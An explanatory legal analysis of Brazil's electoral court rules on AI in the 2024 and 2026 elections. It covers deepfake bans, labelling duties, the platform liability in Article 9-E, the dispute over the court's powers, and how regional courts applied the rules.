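# Brazil's 2024 election rules on AI: the dispute over free speech and the electoral court's powers

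## What did the 2024 resolution require, and which part caused the dispute?

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE) approved Resolution 23.732/2024 on 27 February 2024, ahead of that October's elections for mayors and local councillors. The elections covered 5,568 municipalities and more than 150 million voters. The resolution amended the court's standing regulation on campaign advertising, Resolution 23.610/2019. Campaigns now had to label material they made with artificial intelligence, and could not use deepfakes at all. Platforms, meaning internet services that carry users' posts, had to act against several kinds of content, in some cases without waiting for a judge's order. According to *Regulating the use of AI for Brazilian elections* (2024), an analysis by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, these were among the first rules anywhere on generative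 AI in elections.

Article 9-E caused most of the dispute. It makes platforms liable if they do not immediately take down five kinds of content during the election period. Until then, Brazilian law had shielded platforms from liability in most cases unless they disobeyed a court order. The electoral court, rather than the legislature, changed that rule.

### The court and its regulations

Brazil's courts run its elections. The TSE organises the vote, decides electoral disputes and writes the detailed regulations for each election, while the regional electoral courts oversee the process in the states and municipalities, according to the TSE's *The Court*. Silva, in a University of Brasília thesis on whether this model fits the constitution, writes that it gives the courts judicial, administrative, consultative and rule-making powers.

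The TSE has seven members. Three are justices of the Supreme Federal Court (STF), the country's constitutional court, and two come from the Superior Court of Justice, which sits below it. The President of the Republic appoints the other two from six lawyers the STF selects. Members serve at most two consecutive two-year terms, and the TSE's *Structure* presents this rotation as a way to keep the court apolitical. The TSE's president and vice-president always come from the STF; in February 2024 its president was Alexandre de Moraes. The STF therefore helps fill five of the seven seats, and it also hears constitutional challenges to the TSE's regulations.

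Article 105 of the Elections Law (Law 9.504/1997) allows the TSE to issue the instructions needed to carry out that law. The court must first hear the political parties in public and must publish the instructions by 5 March of the election year. It may not restrict rights or create sanctions that the law does not contain, and much of the later argument about the court's powers depends on this limit.

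### Platform liability before 2024

The ordinary rule on platform liability came from Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, a 2014 statute often called Brazil's internet bill of rights. Under Article 19, a platform becomes liable for a user's post only if it disobeys a specific court order to make the post unavailable. The order must clearly identify the material, which the Superior Court of Justice has taken to mean that the claimant must supply the web address.

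The rule was a response to earlier case law, which reformers thought had encouraged platforms to delete material whenever anyone complained. According to *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* (2025), an early draft of the bill used a notice-and-takedown system, in which a complaint alone obliges a platform to remove material. The drafters then required a judge's decision instead, but kept notice-and-takedown for intimate images published without consent and left copyright to older legislation.

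For some time after 2014, electoral courts still sometimes held platforms liable once an affected candidate or party had notified them. Later changes brought the legislation and the TSE's regulations into line with the Marco Civil. By 2024, Article 57-F of the Elections Law repeated the court-order model for campaign advertising, according to *Judicial activism or democratic safeguard?* (2024), a commentary from CELE, a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires. Article 32 of the TSE's Resolution 23.610/2019 did the same, citing both statutes. The 2024 resolution did not change Article 32, so the amended regulation contains one article under which a platform faces penalties for ignoring a specific judicial decision and another, Article 9-E, under which no such decision is necessary.

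### What the new articles required

Article 9-B deals with labels. When campaign advertising uses AI-made images or sound, whoever is responsible for it must state, explicitly and prominently, that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and must name the technology. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) prescribes a form for each medium:

- a notice at the start of an audio piece;
- a watermark and an audio description for a still image;
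- both of these for video;
- a notice on every page of printed matter.

The resolution does not require labels for touching up the quality of a picture or recording, for logos, or for customary techniques such as montages that put a candidate and a supporter in one photograph. Campaigns may use labeled chatbots and avatars to communicate with voters, but may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. Platforms must immediately remove material that breaks these rules, either on their own initiative or on a judge's order.

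Article 9-C forbids campaigns to use fabricated or manipulated content to spread "notoriously untrue" or decontextualised facts that could harm the balance of the election or the integrity of the electoral process. It also bans deepfakes, whether or not their message is false. This ban covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person to harm or favour a candidacy, even if the person has consented. A campaign that clones its own candidate's voice, with permission and a clear label, still breaks the rule. Read literally, the ban also covers a campaign video with an invented human presenter, which is hard to reconcile with Article 9-B's permission for labelled avatars.

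A breach of Article 9-C counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media. The candidate loses their registration or, if already elected, their office.

It is less clear how far these rules apply beyond the campaigns. DFRLab read them as aimed at media that campaigns produce, with no stated policy for AI material from people with no link to a party or candidate. But Article 3-C extends the labelling rules and the bans of Article 9-C to political content outside the official campaign period, and it imposes the duties on platforms and on the people and organisations "responsible for creating and disseminating" the content.

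Article 9-D requires any platform that carries political content to adopt and publish measures to prevent or reduce the circulation of notoriously untrue or gravely decontextualised facts that could affect the integrity of the electoral process. These measures include suitable terms of use, effective complaint channels, improvements to recommendation systems and, in election years, an assessment of the service's own effect on the election. Platforms may not sell promotion for such material. Once a platform detects it, or a user reports it, the platform must act immediately to end its promotion, its earnings and access to it, and must investigate the accounts behind it. If someone has paid to promote a falsehood, the electoral courts can order the platform to promote a correction free of charge and with the same reach. Under paragraph 4, the platforms' obligations arise from their "duty of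 care" and apply even without notice from a judicial authority.

Article 9-D names no penalty. Article 9-E does attach liability, though to its own list of failures. Platforms are jointly liable, in civil and administrative law, when they do not make content and accounts unavailable immediately, during the election period, in five "cases of risk":

1. anti-democratic conduct, information and acts that violate any of six listed provisions of the Penal Code;
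2. notoriously untrue or gravely decontextualised facts that affect the integrity of the electoral process, including voting and the count;
3. grave, direct and immediate threats of violence, or incitement to violence, against the members and staff of the electoral courts and electoral prosecution service, or against the judiciary's physical infrastructure;
4. hate speech, including the promotion of racism, homophobia and Nazi or fascist ideologies;
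5. content that someone has fabricated or manipulated with digital technology, including AI, and that does not carry the labels the resolution requires.

Only the last of these is about AI. The article does not define "immediate" in hours or specify an event, such as a complaint, from which the time would run. The list has limits. A lie about a candidate's private life falls under the second heading only if it also affects the integrity of the electoral process. Article 9-C forbids campaigns to use even a properly labeled deepfake, but such a deepfake does not obviously fall under the fifth heading.

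Articles 9-F and 9-G address falsehoods that reappear after the TSE has ruled on them. Judges who supervise campaign advertising must follow the TSE's collegiate decisions on identical claims about the voting system, the electoral process or the electoral courts, whether the TSE ordered the content removed or let it stand. The rule also covers edited copies that remain substantially similar. A removal order of this kind may set a deadline of less than 24 hours.

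The TSE must keep a public repository of its decisions, including refusals to remove content. The public can read the ruling, a description of the content and figures on engagement. Any copies of removed posts that platforms supply stay under seal, along with data such as IP addresses, so outsiders can read why the court ordered a removal but cannot check its reasoning against the post itself.

### How Article 9-E entered the text

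The TSE published draft rules and held a public hearing on 25 January 2024. Cármen Lúcia, an STF justice who also sat on the TSE, was the rapporteur, the judge who prepares a text and presents it to the others. She reported that she had used 58 suggestions on the advertising rules, accepted 96 in part and rejected 243. Some of the rejected proposals repeated what the draft already contained.

The TSE's *Análise de Contribuições* (2024) is a table that shows the draft alongside the proposals and the rapporteur's answers. The draft required labels for any digital manipulation, but the rapporteur accepted a proposal to limit this requirement to AI-made multimedia. She accepted a ban on deepfakes, rejected a proposal to allow them with a prominent warning, and refused to define "gravely decontextualised".

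The draft's clause on platforms was fairly narrow. It required a platform to investigate and take down boosted content (posts whose reach someone has paid to extend) after being notified that the content was unlawful. At least eight submissions asked the court to replace "notification" with a court order or judicial decision, several of them using the Marco Civil's phrase "specific court order". The rapporteur rejected them all and accepted another submission that dropped the word "boosted", which extended the duty to ordinary posts. This exchange concerned a clause whose closest successor in the final text is the takedown duty in Article 9-D, though it is easily mistaken for a debate about Article 9-E.

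CELE reported that Article 9-E surprised the organisations that had taken part, because no earlier version had contained it. The comparison table supports this account. None of its rows sets out joint liability for failing to remove the five kinds of content. The only proposal numbered 9-E dealt with algorithmic impact assessments, and the rapporteur refused it.

One participant suggested that platforms should lose the protection of Article 32 for boosted posts containing electoral falsehoods or political violence. The TSE classified the suggestion as outside the draft's scope and without enough support to include, but a month after the hearing it adopted a rule that went much further.

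It is unclear where the clause came from. Cármen Lúcia listed it among the main changes in her written vote but did not explain its origin. She noted that the partly accepted proposals included some from the TSE's own members and from specialists in digital technology, so the clause may have begun inside the court. According to DFRLab, Google and Meta requested a revision that would have freed them from liability for what users post, but the court refused. If the companies made that request during the consultation, they were presumably objecting to the clause on boosted content, since they had not yet seen Article 9-E.

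The seven judges voted on 27 February, a week before the statutory deadline. The minutes in the TSE resolution record one partial dissent, from Floriano de Azevedo Marques, who opposed the ban on paying search engines to show a campaign's content to people who search for a rival's name. Six submissions had asked the court to delete that ban. No judge recorded an objection to Article 9-E, which covers platform liability.

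### What critics accepted and what they attacked

Even critics of the resolution accepted parts of it. CELE called the labelling rules reasonable and welcomed the new advertising libraries as an answer to a long-standing public demand. Article 27-A requires a platform that sells political promotion to keep a searchable, real-time record of each advertisement, its cost, who paid for it and the audience it reached. Previously the public had only the campaigns' own expense statements, which did not show the advertisements' reach.

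Google responded to the ad library requirement by deciding in May 2024 to stop carrying election advertising in Brazil. It said that a real-time record would be technically difficult to keep and that the definition of political content was too broad to monitor. That definition covers bills before Congress and anyone who holds elected office, as well as candidates and parties. X stopped accepting political advertisements at about the same time, and had given no reason when DFRLab published its analysis.

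CELE made two objections to Article 9-E. The first was that the article contradicted the Marco Civil and the Elections Law, although the court's regulations exist to apply statutes, not to amend them. The second was that a platform that risks liability for leaving a post up, but not for deleting it, has reason to delete lawful speech during the weeks when political debate matters most. CELE accepted that the TSE's intentions might be respectable, but argued that the change belonged in Congress, which had been discussing a bill on platform regulation since 2020.

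## Did the court make law that only Congress could make?

CELE argues that the change belonged in Congress because the Constitution reserves electoral law to the federal legislature. Article 105 of the Elections Law, in wording that dates from 2009, allows the TSE only to issue regulations that put the statute into effect, without new restrictions or sanctions. On this reading, the TSE exceeds its power if an instruction changes a rule that Congress has made, even if the change is sensible.

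Article 9-E appears to make law that only Congress could make, because it dispenses with the court order that Article 19 of the Marco Civil and Article 57-F of the Elections Law both required. CELE argued that the two regimes cannot coexist in one legal system. Costa makes the same argument about the Marco Civil in *O uso da inteligência artificial na propaganda eleitoral brasileira*, published in an electoral court's journal. Article 9-D may have the same problem. Santos, in a 2025 monograph on the resolution, classifies the article's duty to act on users' reports as notice-and-takedown, which the Marco Civil had largely ruled out.

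Article 57-F is a bigger legal obstacle for the TSE than the Marco Civil. The Marco Civil is a general internet law, and elections might well need special rules, but Article 57-F is itself a special rule for elections. It is also part of the statute that the TSE must execute under Article 105.

It is less clear that Article 9-E creates a forbidden "sanction", because it sets no fine and a duty to compensate someone is not obviously a penalty. But critics do not need this point if they are right that an instruction that reverses a statute is not regulatory at all.

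The objection to Article 9-C is that candidates can lose their registration or office over a deepfake, although no electoral statute mentioned deepfakes when the TSE adopted the resolution. The usual principle is that only a statute can create a prohibition with penalties this heavy. Augusto Aras, then Prosecutor General and head of the federal prosecution service, had relied on this principle in the Procuradoria-Geral da República's *Petição Inicial AJCONST/PGR Nº 743894/2022* (2022), a suit against an earlier TSE resolution.

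### Where the TSE's defenders find the power

One defence rests on an older and broader provision, Article 23, IX of the 1965 Electoral Code, which lets the TSE issue whatever instructions it considers "convenient" for executing the Code. Zimpel and Marques (2025) set out this defence in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 7261*, although they end up criticising the court. As they present it, the power is regulatory and ranks below statute, but it still allows the TSE to act against conduct that no statute expressly covers, so long as the conduct attacks the electoral order. They link this power to the electoral courts' "police power", the authority to stop unlawful campaigning without waiting for a full trial.

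This argument is weaker than it seems. If Article 23, IX had no limits, the limits in Article 105, which Congress wrote more than forty years later, would have no effect. Article 23, IX also concerns the execution of the Code, whereas the rules on internet campaigning are in the Elections Law.

Article 57-J of the Elections Law gives the TSE better support, because in it Congress told the court to regulate Articles 57-A to 57-I according to the technology available at each election. That includes Article 57-F, so the TSE has an express mandate to adapt the rule on platform liability. Aras anticipated this argument in 2022 and answered that the court may take new technology into account but may not produce rules detached from existing legislation. The label requirement in Article 9-B seems to be allowed under that test, as would a rule on how platforms should identify copies of a post that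 a judge has already condemned. Removing the judge's role is much harder to describe as an adaptation.

The defence of Article 9-C is instead that it creates no new penalty and only tells candidates in advance what the courts will treat as abuse. Article 22 of Complementary Law 64/1990, the statute on ineligibility, already covers abuse of power and misuse of the media in elections. In *Voto*, an opinion in the suit that Aras brought, STF justice Edson Fachin (2022) named Article 22 as the legal basis for the TSE's action against false news. He distinguished such abuse from ordinary irregular advertising, for which the Elections Law offers a right of reply.

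There is a precedent for this. The STF had upheld a TSE decision that removed a state legislator from office for conduct that included spreading false claims about the electronic voting system, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Office of the Prosecutor-General v. TSE Resolution No. 23.714/2022* (2025), a case analysis from Columbia University. Justice Gilmar Mendes rejected the complaint that the TSE had invented a new rule. He cited a TSE judgment on the 2016 elections, which had already held that misuse of the media included misuse of the internet.

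The defence works well for a deepfake that deceives voters, but less well for a labelled clone of the candidate's own voice that contains nothing false. The legislator lost office after judges had examined his conduct, whereas Article 9-C classes a whole category of conduct as abusive in advance, including cases in which nobody has lied.

### The 2022 resolution and ADI 7261

The STF ruled on a similar dispute, ADI 7261, ten weeks before the TSE adopted the 2024 resolution. The case was a direct action of unconstitutionality, a suit that asks the STF to strike down a rule itself rather than decide how it applies to a particular case. It challenged Resolution 23.714/2022, which the TSE approved on 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential run-off. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução Nº 23.714* (2022) lists Alexandre de Moraes, then the TSE's president, as rapporteur.

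That resolution prohibited the spread of facts that were "knowingly untrue or gravely decontextualised" and affected the integrity of the electoral process. It gave the TSE several ways to enforce the ban:

- The court could order a platform to remove a post. Fines of R$100,000 to R$150,000 an hour began two hours after notice of the order, or one hour around polling day.
- Its president could extend a ruling of the full court to other posts with identical content.
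- It could temporarily suspend accounts that persistently published false or decontextualised information about the electoral process.
- If a platform repeatedly disobeyed, the president could suspend access to it for up to 24 hours, and double the period after each further breach.

The resolution also banned paid campaign advertising online from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it.

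Aras sued the next day. He accepted the aim of protecting the election but argued that the court had made itself a "positive legislator". The resolution came more than seven months after the 5 March deadline in Article 105. It banned paid advertising that the Elections Law allowed, and it let the court's president act alone where the full court should decide. Aras also compared the new fines with those of R$5,000 to R$30,000 in the Elections Law and put the increase at about 400%. The two are not quite comparable, because the Elections Law fines people who post or benefit from unlawful advertising, whereas the new fines were for platforms that ignored an order.

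The case went to Fachin, who had presided over the TSE until August that year, as Brasil de Fato reported. He refused to suspend the resolution. Aras appealed at once in the Procuradoria-Geral da República's *Petição AJCONST/PGR Nº 745555/2022* (2022). The STF decided the case itself on 19 December 2023, upholding the resolution in full.

Much of Fachin's interim opinion was about timing. With the run-off days away, he thought the STF should defer to the TSE and allow it some room for "regulatory experimentation". He also gave reasons that would apply at any time. He wrote that regulations do not have to repeat the statute, and that nobody knew of false news in its present form when Congress passed the Elections Law in 1997. The TSE's standing regulation on advertising had already banned the same kind of falsehood. Fachin denied that the resolution amounted to censorship, because judges would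 intervene only after publication and only during the election period.

Global Freedom of Expression reports that Fachin addressed the point about Congress in the final judgment. He said the pending bills on false news were not part of the law that the TSE had to apply, because Congress had not voted on them. Moraes agreed and described the resolution as a means of democratic self-defence.

Justice André Mendonça dissented in part. He would have struck down the suspension of accounts and of whole platforms, because both prevent lawful future speech to avoid possible violations. He also argued that if the TSE used its full discretion to define false news, it could make the bill on platforms then before Congress largely unnecessary, and that rules that broad were primarily for Congress to write. He voted to uphold the rest of the resolution.

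The reasoning that prevailed has two weak points. First, Fachin wrote that there was no apparent conflict with the Marco Civil because the resolution did not contemplate suspending internet providers or messaging services. Yet Article 5 of the resolution, which he had quoted in full, allowed the TSE's president to suspend access to a platform. Second, the STF hears direct actions against TSE resolutions only when they are "primary" norms, general rules that stand on their own and do more than fill in a statute. Fachin accepted that this resolution qualified, and quoted the electoral-law scholar José Jairo Gomes for the view that TSE resolutions have the force of law. He then upheld it as a legitimate exercise of regulatory power. It is not easy to see how a rule can be primary enough for the STF to review and still be merely regulatory, as Article 105 requires.

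### Does the precedent cover Article 9-E?

ADI 7261 strongly suggests that the STF would side with the TSE. In that case, the court upheld the 2022 resolution, which was in some ways more vulnerable than the 2024 one because it missed the statutory deadline and set its own fines. Although Article 9-E was missing from the draft, the 2024 resolution met the deadline and followed a public hearing, so the court would probably uphold it too.

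The reasoning applies less well to Article 9-E. In 2022, a platform had to remove a post only after the TSE issued a reasoned decision identifying the post's address. The fines were severe and the deadline was short, but the rule still followed the Marco Civil's court-order model. Under Article 9-E, a platform may be liable before a judge looks at the content. Fachin's answer on censorship depended on judicial control, which Article 9-E leaves out.

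His argument from the age of the Elections Law is also weaker on platform liability. The TSE could claim to be filling a gap on modern disinformation, because the statute had no rule written for it, but Article 57-F already supplied a rule on platform liability. The TSE was not acting in an emergency either, since in February 2024 the vote was more than seven months away.

Fachin wrote that political advertising on the internet follows different legal rules from other online communication. This might help the TSE, because it suggests that the Marco Civil need not govern such advertising. But Article 9-E applies to much more than advertising, including hate speech from users with no connection to a campaign and threats against electoral staff.

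ADI 7261 therefore supports the TSE's power to prohibit electoral disinformation and enforce the ban through orders, but it does not settle whether the TSE can replace a liability rule that Congress wrote.

### The STF's ruling on Article 19

In June 2025 the STF held that Article 19 of the Marco Civil was partly unconstitutional. The court revisited the wording of the judgment in 2026, when it decided requests to clarify it. *Proposta Consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli* sets out the consolidated text. It is headed as a proposal, but it also notes where the majority outvoted individual justices. It states that Article 19 is partly unconstitutional because the court-order rule does not sufficiently protect fundamental rights and democracy.

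Under this text, a platform is generally liable for criminal or otherwise unlawful posts under the notice rule that the Marco Civil had reserved for intimate images. It can avoid liability by showing that, after careful analysis, there was reasonable doubt about whether the post was unlawful. The court-order rule still applies to attacks on a person's honour and to private communication by e-mail or messaging service. For paid advertisements and artificial distribution networks, the platform is presumed to be at fault even without a notice.

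The STF also imposed a duty to remove some content immediately, which resembles Article 9-E. Both lists begin with anti-democratic acts, tied to six provisions of the Penal Code, and both cover incitement to racial discrimination. The STF's list also covers terrorism, incitement to suicide, crimes against women, sexual crimes against children and human trafficking. It does not include untrue or decontextualised facts about an election, or unlabelled AI material. The STF's duty is also less strict, because a platform breaches it only through a "systemic failure" to take adequate measures, and one illegal post is not enough. Article 9-E has no such condition.

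Under the second item, platforms are subject to civil liability on these terms until Congress passes new legislation, except that the "specific provisions of electoral legislation" and the TSE's normative acts continue to apply. The 2026 wording thus keeps the TSE's rules in force alongside the new general regime.

Under the ruling, the court-order requirement in Article 19 is no longer the general rule, so Article 9-E contradicts the Marco Civil much less than it did. But the ruling takes effect only from 5 August 2025, apart from continuing acts, so Article 19 was still in force as Congress had written it during the 2024 elections.

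The conflict with the Elections Law remains because Article 57-F is also a specific provision of electoral legislation, so the exception preserves both it and Article 9-E. The STF has kept a statute that requires a court order and a regulation that does not, without explaining how to reconcile them. Under the ordinary hierarchy of norms, the statute should prevail.

The clause also does not settle who had the power to make Article 9-E. A judgment on another statute can leave the TSE's acts in force without finding each of them valid, and that would not make an act beyond the TSE's powers lawful. The STF can declare a statute unconstitutional, which is how it changed Article 19. The TSE had no such declaration to rely on in February 2024, when it wrote a different rule into a regulation. The best reading is probably that the STF tolerates Article 9-E and would be reluctant to strike it down,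 but has not answered the objection based on Article 105.

### The bills in Congress

Toffoli's text also includes an appeal to Congress to pass a law correcting the defects of the present system. Lucas Conceição had wanted Congress to legislate from the start. In Verfassungsblog's *Brazilian Judges Regulate Elections … and AI* (2024), published two weeks after the TSE's vote, he argued that the judges had pre-empted Bill 2630/2020, on disinformation and platforms, and Bill 2338/2023, on artificial intelligence.

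This criticism is wider than the one about Article 105, and would still apply if the TSE had stayed within its powers. Congress had convened legal specialists to work on the subject, and Conceição complained that the court wrote its rules without properly engaging with their reports. Moraes, as president of the TSE, had even delivered proposals for the bills. The court's rules set duties for candidates and platforms but left it unclear whether the companies that build AI systems had any. Conceição contrasted this with the European Union, where a general AI law was to classify systems for influencing voters as high-risk, and national electoral bodies would then work out how to apply it.

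The point about developers seems right, but it follows partly from what an electoral court does. The TSE can regulate campaigns and, more controversially, the services that carry them. It could hardly write a general law for the AI industry. That is a reason to want a statute, but a weak reason to go without election rules in the meantime.

The TSE's defenders reply that Congress had years to act and did not, while the election date was fixed. Fachin's remark about pending bills is a version of this argument. Bruno Augusto Nonato's article in a journal of the TRE-RJ, Rio de Janeiro's regional electoral court, likewise discusses the TSE's resolutions in terms of the legislature's "omission". This argument explains why the court felt it had to do something about deepfakes, which the statutes did not address, but it is a poor justification for Article 9-E. Congress had already legislated on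 platform liability, and its failure to replace that rule could equally mean there was no majority for a different one.

Congress has continued to delay. In November 2025 Global Freedom of Expression still described bill 2630/2020 as under debate, and under the STF's 2026 wording the court's own regime is a stopgap until new legislation arrives. In March the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2026) amended its advertising rules again, in time for that year's general elections.

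## Are the standards too vague, and do they lead platforms to remove lawful speech?

Critics say that Article 9-E, even if the TSE had the power to write it, is too vague about what platforms must delete. They object mainly to the expressions "gravely decontextualised", "integrity of the electoral process", "immediate" and "hate speech". They also argue that the threat of liability pushes platforms to delete content whenever the wording leaves room for doubt. The text and the court rulings give good support to the complaint about vagueness. The claim about platforms' behaviour is plausible but much harder to test.

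### The contested words

The phrase "gravely decontextualised" targets true material presented so as to mislead, but the rapporteur had refused to define it. The threshold also differs between the resolution's articles. Articles 9-D and 9-E require grave decontextualisation, whereas Article 9-C, under which a candidate can lose office, omits "gravely" and instead requires that the content could harm the balance of the election or the integrity of the process.

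That test seems able to catch fairly ordinary campaigning. *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024* (Leite and Azeredo, 2025) describes a case from Pranchita, a town in Paraná, where a party posted photographs of the Independence Day parade with its candidates' pictures and its logo added. The regional court accepted that candidates may attend such events and publicise them, but it still found a breach of Article 9-C because the edited pictures implied that the teachers, municipal staff and church group in the parade supported the party.

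Article 9-E mentions voting, counting and the totalling of votes only as examples, so it is unclear what else "integrity of the electoral process" covers. A post with a false voting date is an easy case. Leite and Azeredo worry about harder ones, such as a candidate who comments on a bill to change the electoral system or posts a video about an appeal to the TSE over some irregularity. They point to *Capriles v. Venezuela*, in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in October 2024 that states must offer effective remedies for electoral irregularities. Venezuela's electoral council had answered none of the candidate's more than 300 complaints. A platform that deletes every allegation of irregularity would also delete the kind of complaints those remedies are meant to address.

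It is also unclear when "immediate" starts. The Brazilian Report's *Is Brazil going too far to curb AI-generated disinformation?* listed three possible starting points: publication, detection by the platform, and each report from a user. Leite and Azeredo assume that the duty follows a notification. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a joint note by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and two Brazilian research organisations, raises the possibility that the duty begins with a court order. If so, Article 9-E would be consistent with the Marco Civil, and much of the dispute would disappear. That is not the natural reading, because an article that merely repeated the court-order rule would add very little. But two years after the TSE adopted the article, specialists still disagreed about when liability begins.

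The clause on hate speech names some examples that moderators can use, such as racism. But it also includes "hateful" ideologies and "any other forms of discrimination", which makes its definition of hate speech partly circular.

The defenders have some good answers. The clause on anti-democratic acts cites specific articles of the Penal Code, including those on coups and the violent abolition of the democratic order. Leite and Azeredo regard the list in Article 9-E as exhaustive, so nobody can extend it by analogy, and think this gives candidates and platforms more certainty. The liability applies only during the election period, and the labelling rule exempts routine edits and customary montages. One could also argue that a precise definition of deception would mostly help people who want to deceive in ways that fall just outside the definition.

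These answers partly meet the criticism, but a reference to the Penal Code does not make the rules easy for platforms to apply. A moderator has to guess from a post whether somebody has committed a crime, which a judge would decide only after hearing evidence. The labelling rule is also vague, since "synthetic content" includes anything that digital technology has "significantly modified", and Leite and Azeredo note that the resolution does not explain "significantly".

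### Why a cautious platform might delete lawful posts

Suppose a platform earns R$1 from carrying a post, must pay R$10,000 for leaving up an unlawful post, and pays nothing for deleting a lawful one. If *p* is the chance that a post is unlawful, leaving it up is worth 1 − 10,000*p* reais on average, which is negative once *p* exceeds 0.01%. If the platform has 1,000 posts, each with a 1% chance of being unlawful, it deletes them all, although about 990 are lawful.

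Under the court-order rule, the platform is liable only if it disobeys a judge. It can leave all 1,000 posts up, then delete the ten or so that a judge rules unlawful. But unlawful posts stay online while the judge decides, and a lie that appears two days before the vote may have influenced voters by then.

The example exaggerates the problem. Users complain or leave when platforms delete lawful posts and, more importantly, few unlawful posts are likely to end in a payment. If only one in a hundred does, the threshold rises from 0.01% to 1%. The incentive to remove posts remains, but its strength depends heavily on enforcement.

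Leite and Azeredo describe how such a deletion might happen. Somebody posts a genuine old video of a candidate opposing a policy they now support. The candidate reports it as unlabelled AI, and the platform, fearing a penalty, takes it down without asking the person who posted it. Leite and Azeredo suggest giving that person 12 or 24 hours to reply in some cases, though not where the post plainly incites violence or promotes Nazism.

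The Brazilian Report adds that electoral falsehoods are harder to detect than images of child abuse or pirated files, because they depend on context. Its example is "Selma's Party", the code name extremists used to plan the riots of 8 January 2023. A filter would probably have missed the name. Strict liability could therefore lead platforms to delete lawful posts while leaving dangerous ones up. More than 50 civil society and academic organisations raised concerns about the new advertising rules, according to the same article.

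### How the regional courts applied the rules in 2024

Two studies examined rulings by the regional courts. Caballero, Ammon and colleagues (2024), in *Construindo Consensos*, a report from the Brasília teaching and research institute IDP, searched two databases for rulings that mentioned deepfakes. They found 57 by 19 September 2024 and examined all but one, which was under seal. Almost all concerned material from before the official campaign. Leite and Azeredo searched for "artificial intelligence" in rulings made by panels of judges between March and December 2024 and found 310, not all of which discussed the resolution. They read a selection of these closely, so their cases illustrate the courts' reasoning but do not give reliable proportions.

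Caballero and colleagues found that the courts disagreed about what a deepfake is. Some required the content to seem authentic. São Paulo's regional court allowed a video that put Mayor Ricardo Nunes's face on Ken from the film *Barbie*, and Mato Grosso do Sul's held that a synthetic voice mocking a town's potholes was not enough. Minas Gerais's court, however, held that the ban applied whether or not a video misled anyone. It ordered the removal of a labelled video, posted by a candidate for deputy mayor of Uberlândia, in which his dead grandfather, a former mayor, embraced him.

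Maranhão's regional court reached different results in two cases that Leite and Azeredo describe. In Icatu, a video made with AI and shared in WhatsApp groups imitated a news flash by the television presenter William Bonner. The fake Bonner announced that the town's councillors had been missing for more than three years and had just turned up. The court treated the video as humorous political criticism, found no sophisticated manipulation, and rejected the claim of unlawful early campaigning. But on a literal reading of Article 9-C, the video looks very much like a deepfake, because it used a synthetic version of a real person to mock local politicians before an election.

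In Santa Luzia, the same court condemned a video in which politicians seemed to confess to belonging to a corrupt gang. It accepted that lawyers might find the editing crude but thought it could still mislead voters in a town with an electorate of about 45,000. Both results are defensible, because accusing people of crimes is more serious than teasing them about absence. But it would have been hard to predict from the text of the rules that the first video was lawful.

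Courts also disagreed about whether proving manipulation required an expert. In Pernambuco, a judge thought the crude dubbing of a video was obvious without one. In Minas Gerais, a lower court fined a council candidate R$50,000 and barred her from office for eight years, partly over a supposed deepfake. The regional court annulled the judgment because nobody had examined the audio. The appeal judge could not tell whether AI had altered the video.

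These cases support the criticism that the standards are vague. In them, judges also protected satire, which counts in the TSE's favour. In about a quarter of the cases that Caballero and colleagues examined, the court decided that the content was not electoral. But the judges gave this protection after hearing both sides, and under Article 9-E, platforms are supposed to act before then.

The studies offer much less evidence on over-removal. None of the rulings that Leite and Azeredo discuss held a platform liable under Article 9-E; the disputes were about candidates, parties and people who shared videos. Caballero and colleagues report 22 cases that relied on Articles 9, 9-A, 9-C and 9-H, but do not list Article 9-E. Neither study measured what platforms deleted on their own initiative. A search of rulings could hardly do so, because these deletions produce no ruling unless the user sues.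 The TSE's repository of removal decisions was still empty when Caballero and colleagues finished their research.

Google's withdrawal from election advertising is the clearest example of a company refusing to carry lawful speech because of the resolution, since it affected all paid election messages, including truthful ones. But Google was reacting to the advertising-library rules, so its decision is weak evidence about the effects of Article 9-E.

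### What changed in March 2026

Resolution 23.755/2026, which the TSE adopted on 2 March 2026, extended Article 9-E. A platform can now be liable for synthetic content that breaks any of the resolution's bans, even if the content is labeled. The article also covers copies of posts that an electoral court has already ordered removed, and political violence against women. In a University of Brasília dissertation on 101 regional rulings from the 2024 elections, Azevedo concludes that deepfakes of women candidates are a form of political violence, which supports the last addition. However, it gives platforms another category to interpret for themselves.

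The clause on copies has made "immediate" even harder to understand. It applies without a "new specific court order" once a platform knows of the earlier decision. Boselli and colleagues point out that this could imply that the other items do require an order. They also find a conflict with Article 28, which keeps the court-order rule for most paid promotion and lists four exceptions that do not include hate speech. If Article 28 prevails, a platform has more protection for a hateful post it was paid to promote than for one it carried free. They asked the TSE to state which rule applies.

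The new resolution gives users some protection when a platform removes promoted content under one of those four exceptions. The platform must give the user its reasons and allow an appeal. The user can also ask a court to restore the post, but must show that it was lawful. Boselli and colleagues welcome this as the first procedural safeguard of its kind in the electoral rules, but regret that it is so narrow. In the invented example, an appeal makes a wrongful deletion a little more expensive, but only for a small class of posts. However, the TSE did not add the STF's "systemic failure" condition to Article 9-E.

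Article 9-I allows a judge, giving reasons, to reverse the burden of proof when manipulation is technically difficult to prove. The person who posted the content must then show how and at what stages they used AI, and that the information is true. This helps victims of convincing fakes, but someone who shared another person's video may not have the original files, and the owner of an authentic recording may be unable to prove that it was made without AI. A campaign could exploit this by challenging genuine material.

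The other change bans new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure. The ban runs from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, and covers even unpaid posts and content labelled as synthetic. Boselli and colleagues presume that the TSE had in mind a fake video from Buenos Aires in 2025, in which former president Mauricio Macri appeared to announce, hours before the polls opened, that his party's candidate had withdrawn. There is little time to correct a lie told so close to a vote. The new ban still puzzled Boselli and colleagues, because the existing ban on deepfakes, read literally, already seemed to cover most of this material all year round.

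They were more positive about the new duties for companies that offer AI systems. Those systems may no longer recommend or rank candidates, even when a user asks, or create sexual images of them. These duties partly address the complaint that the 2024 rules ignored AI developers.

### The narrower definition of "deepfake"

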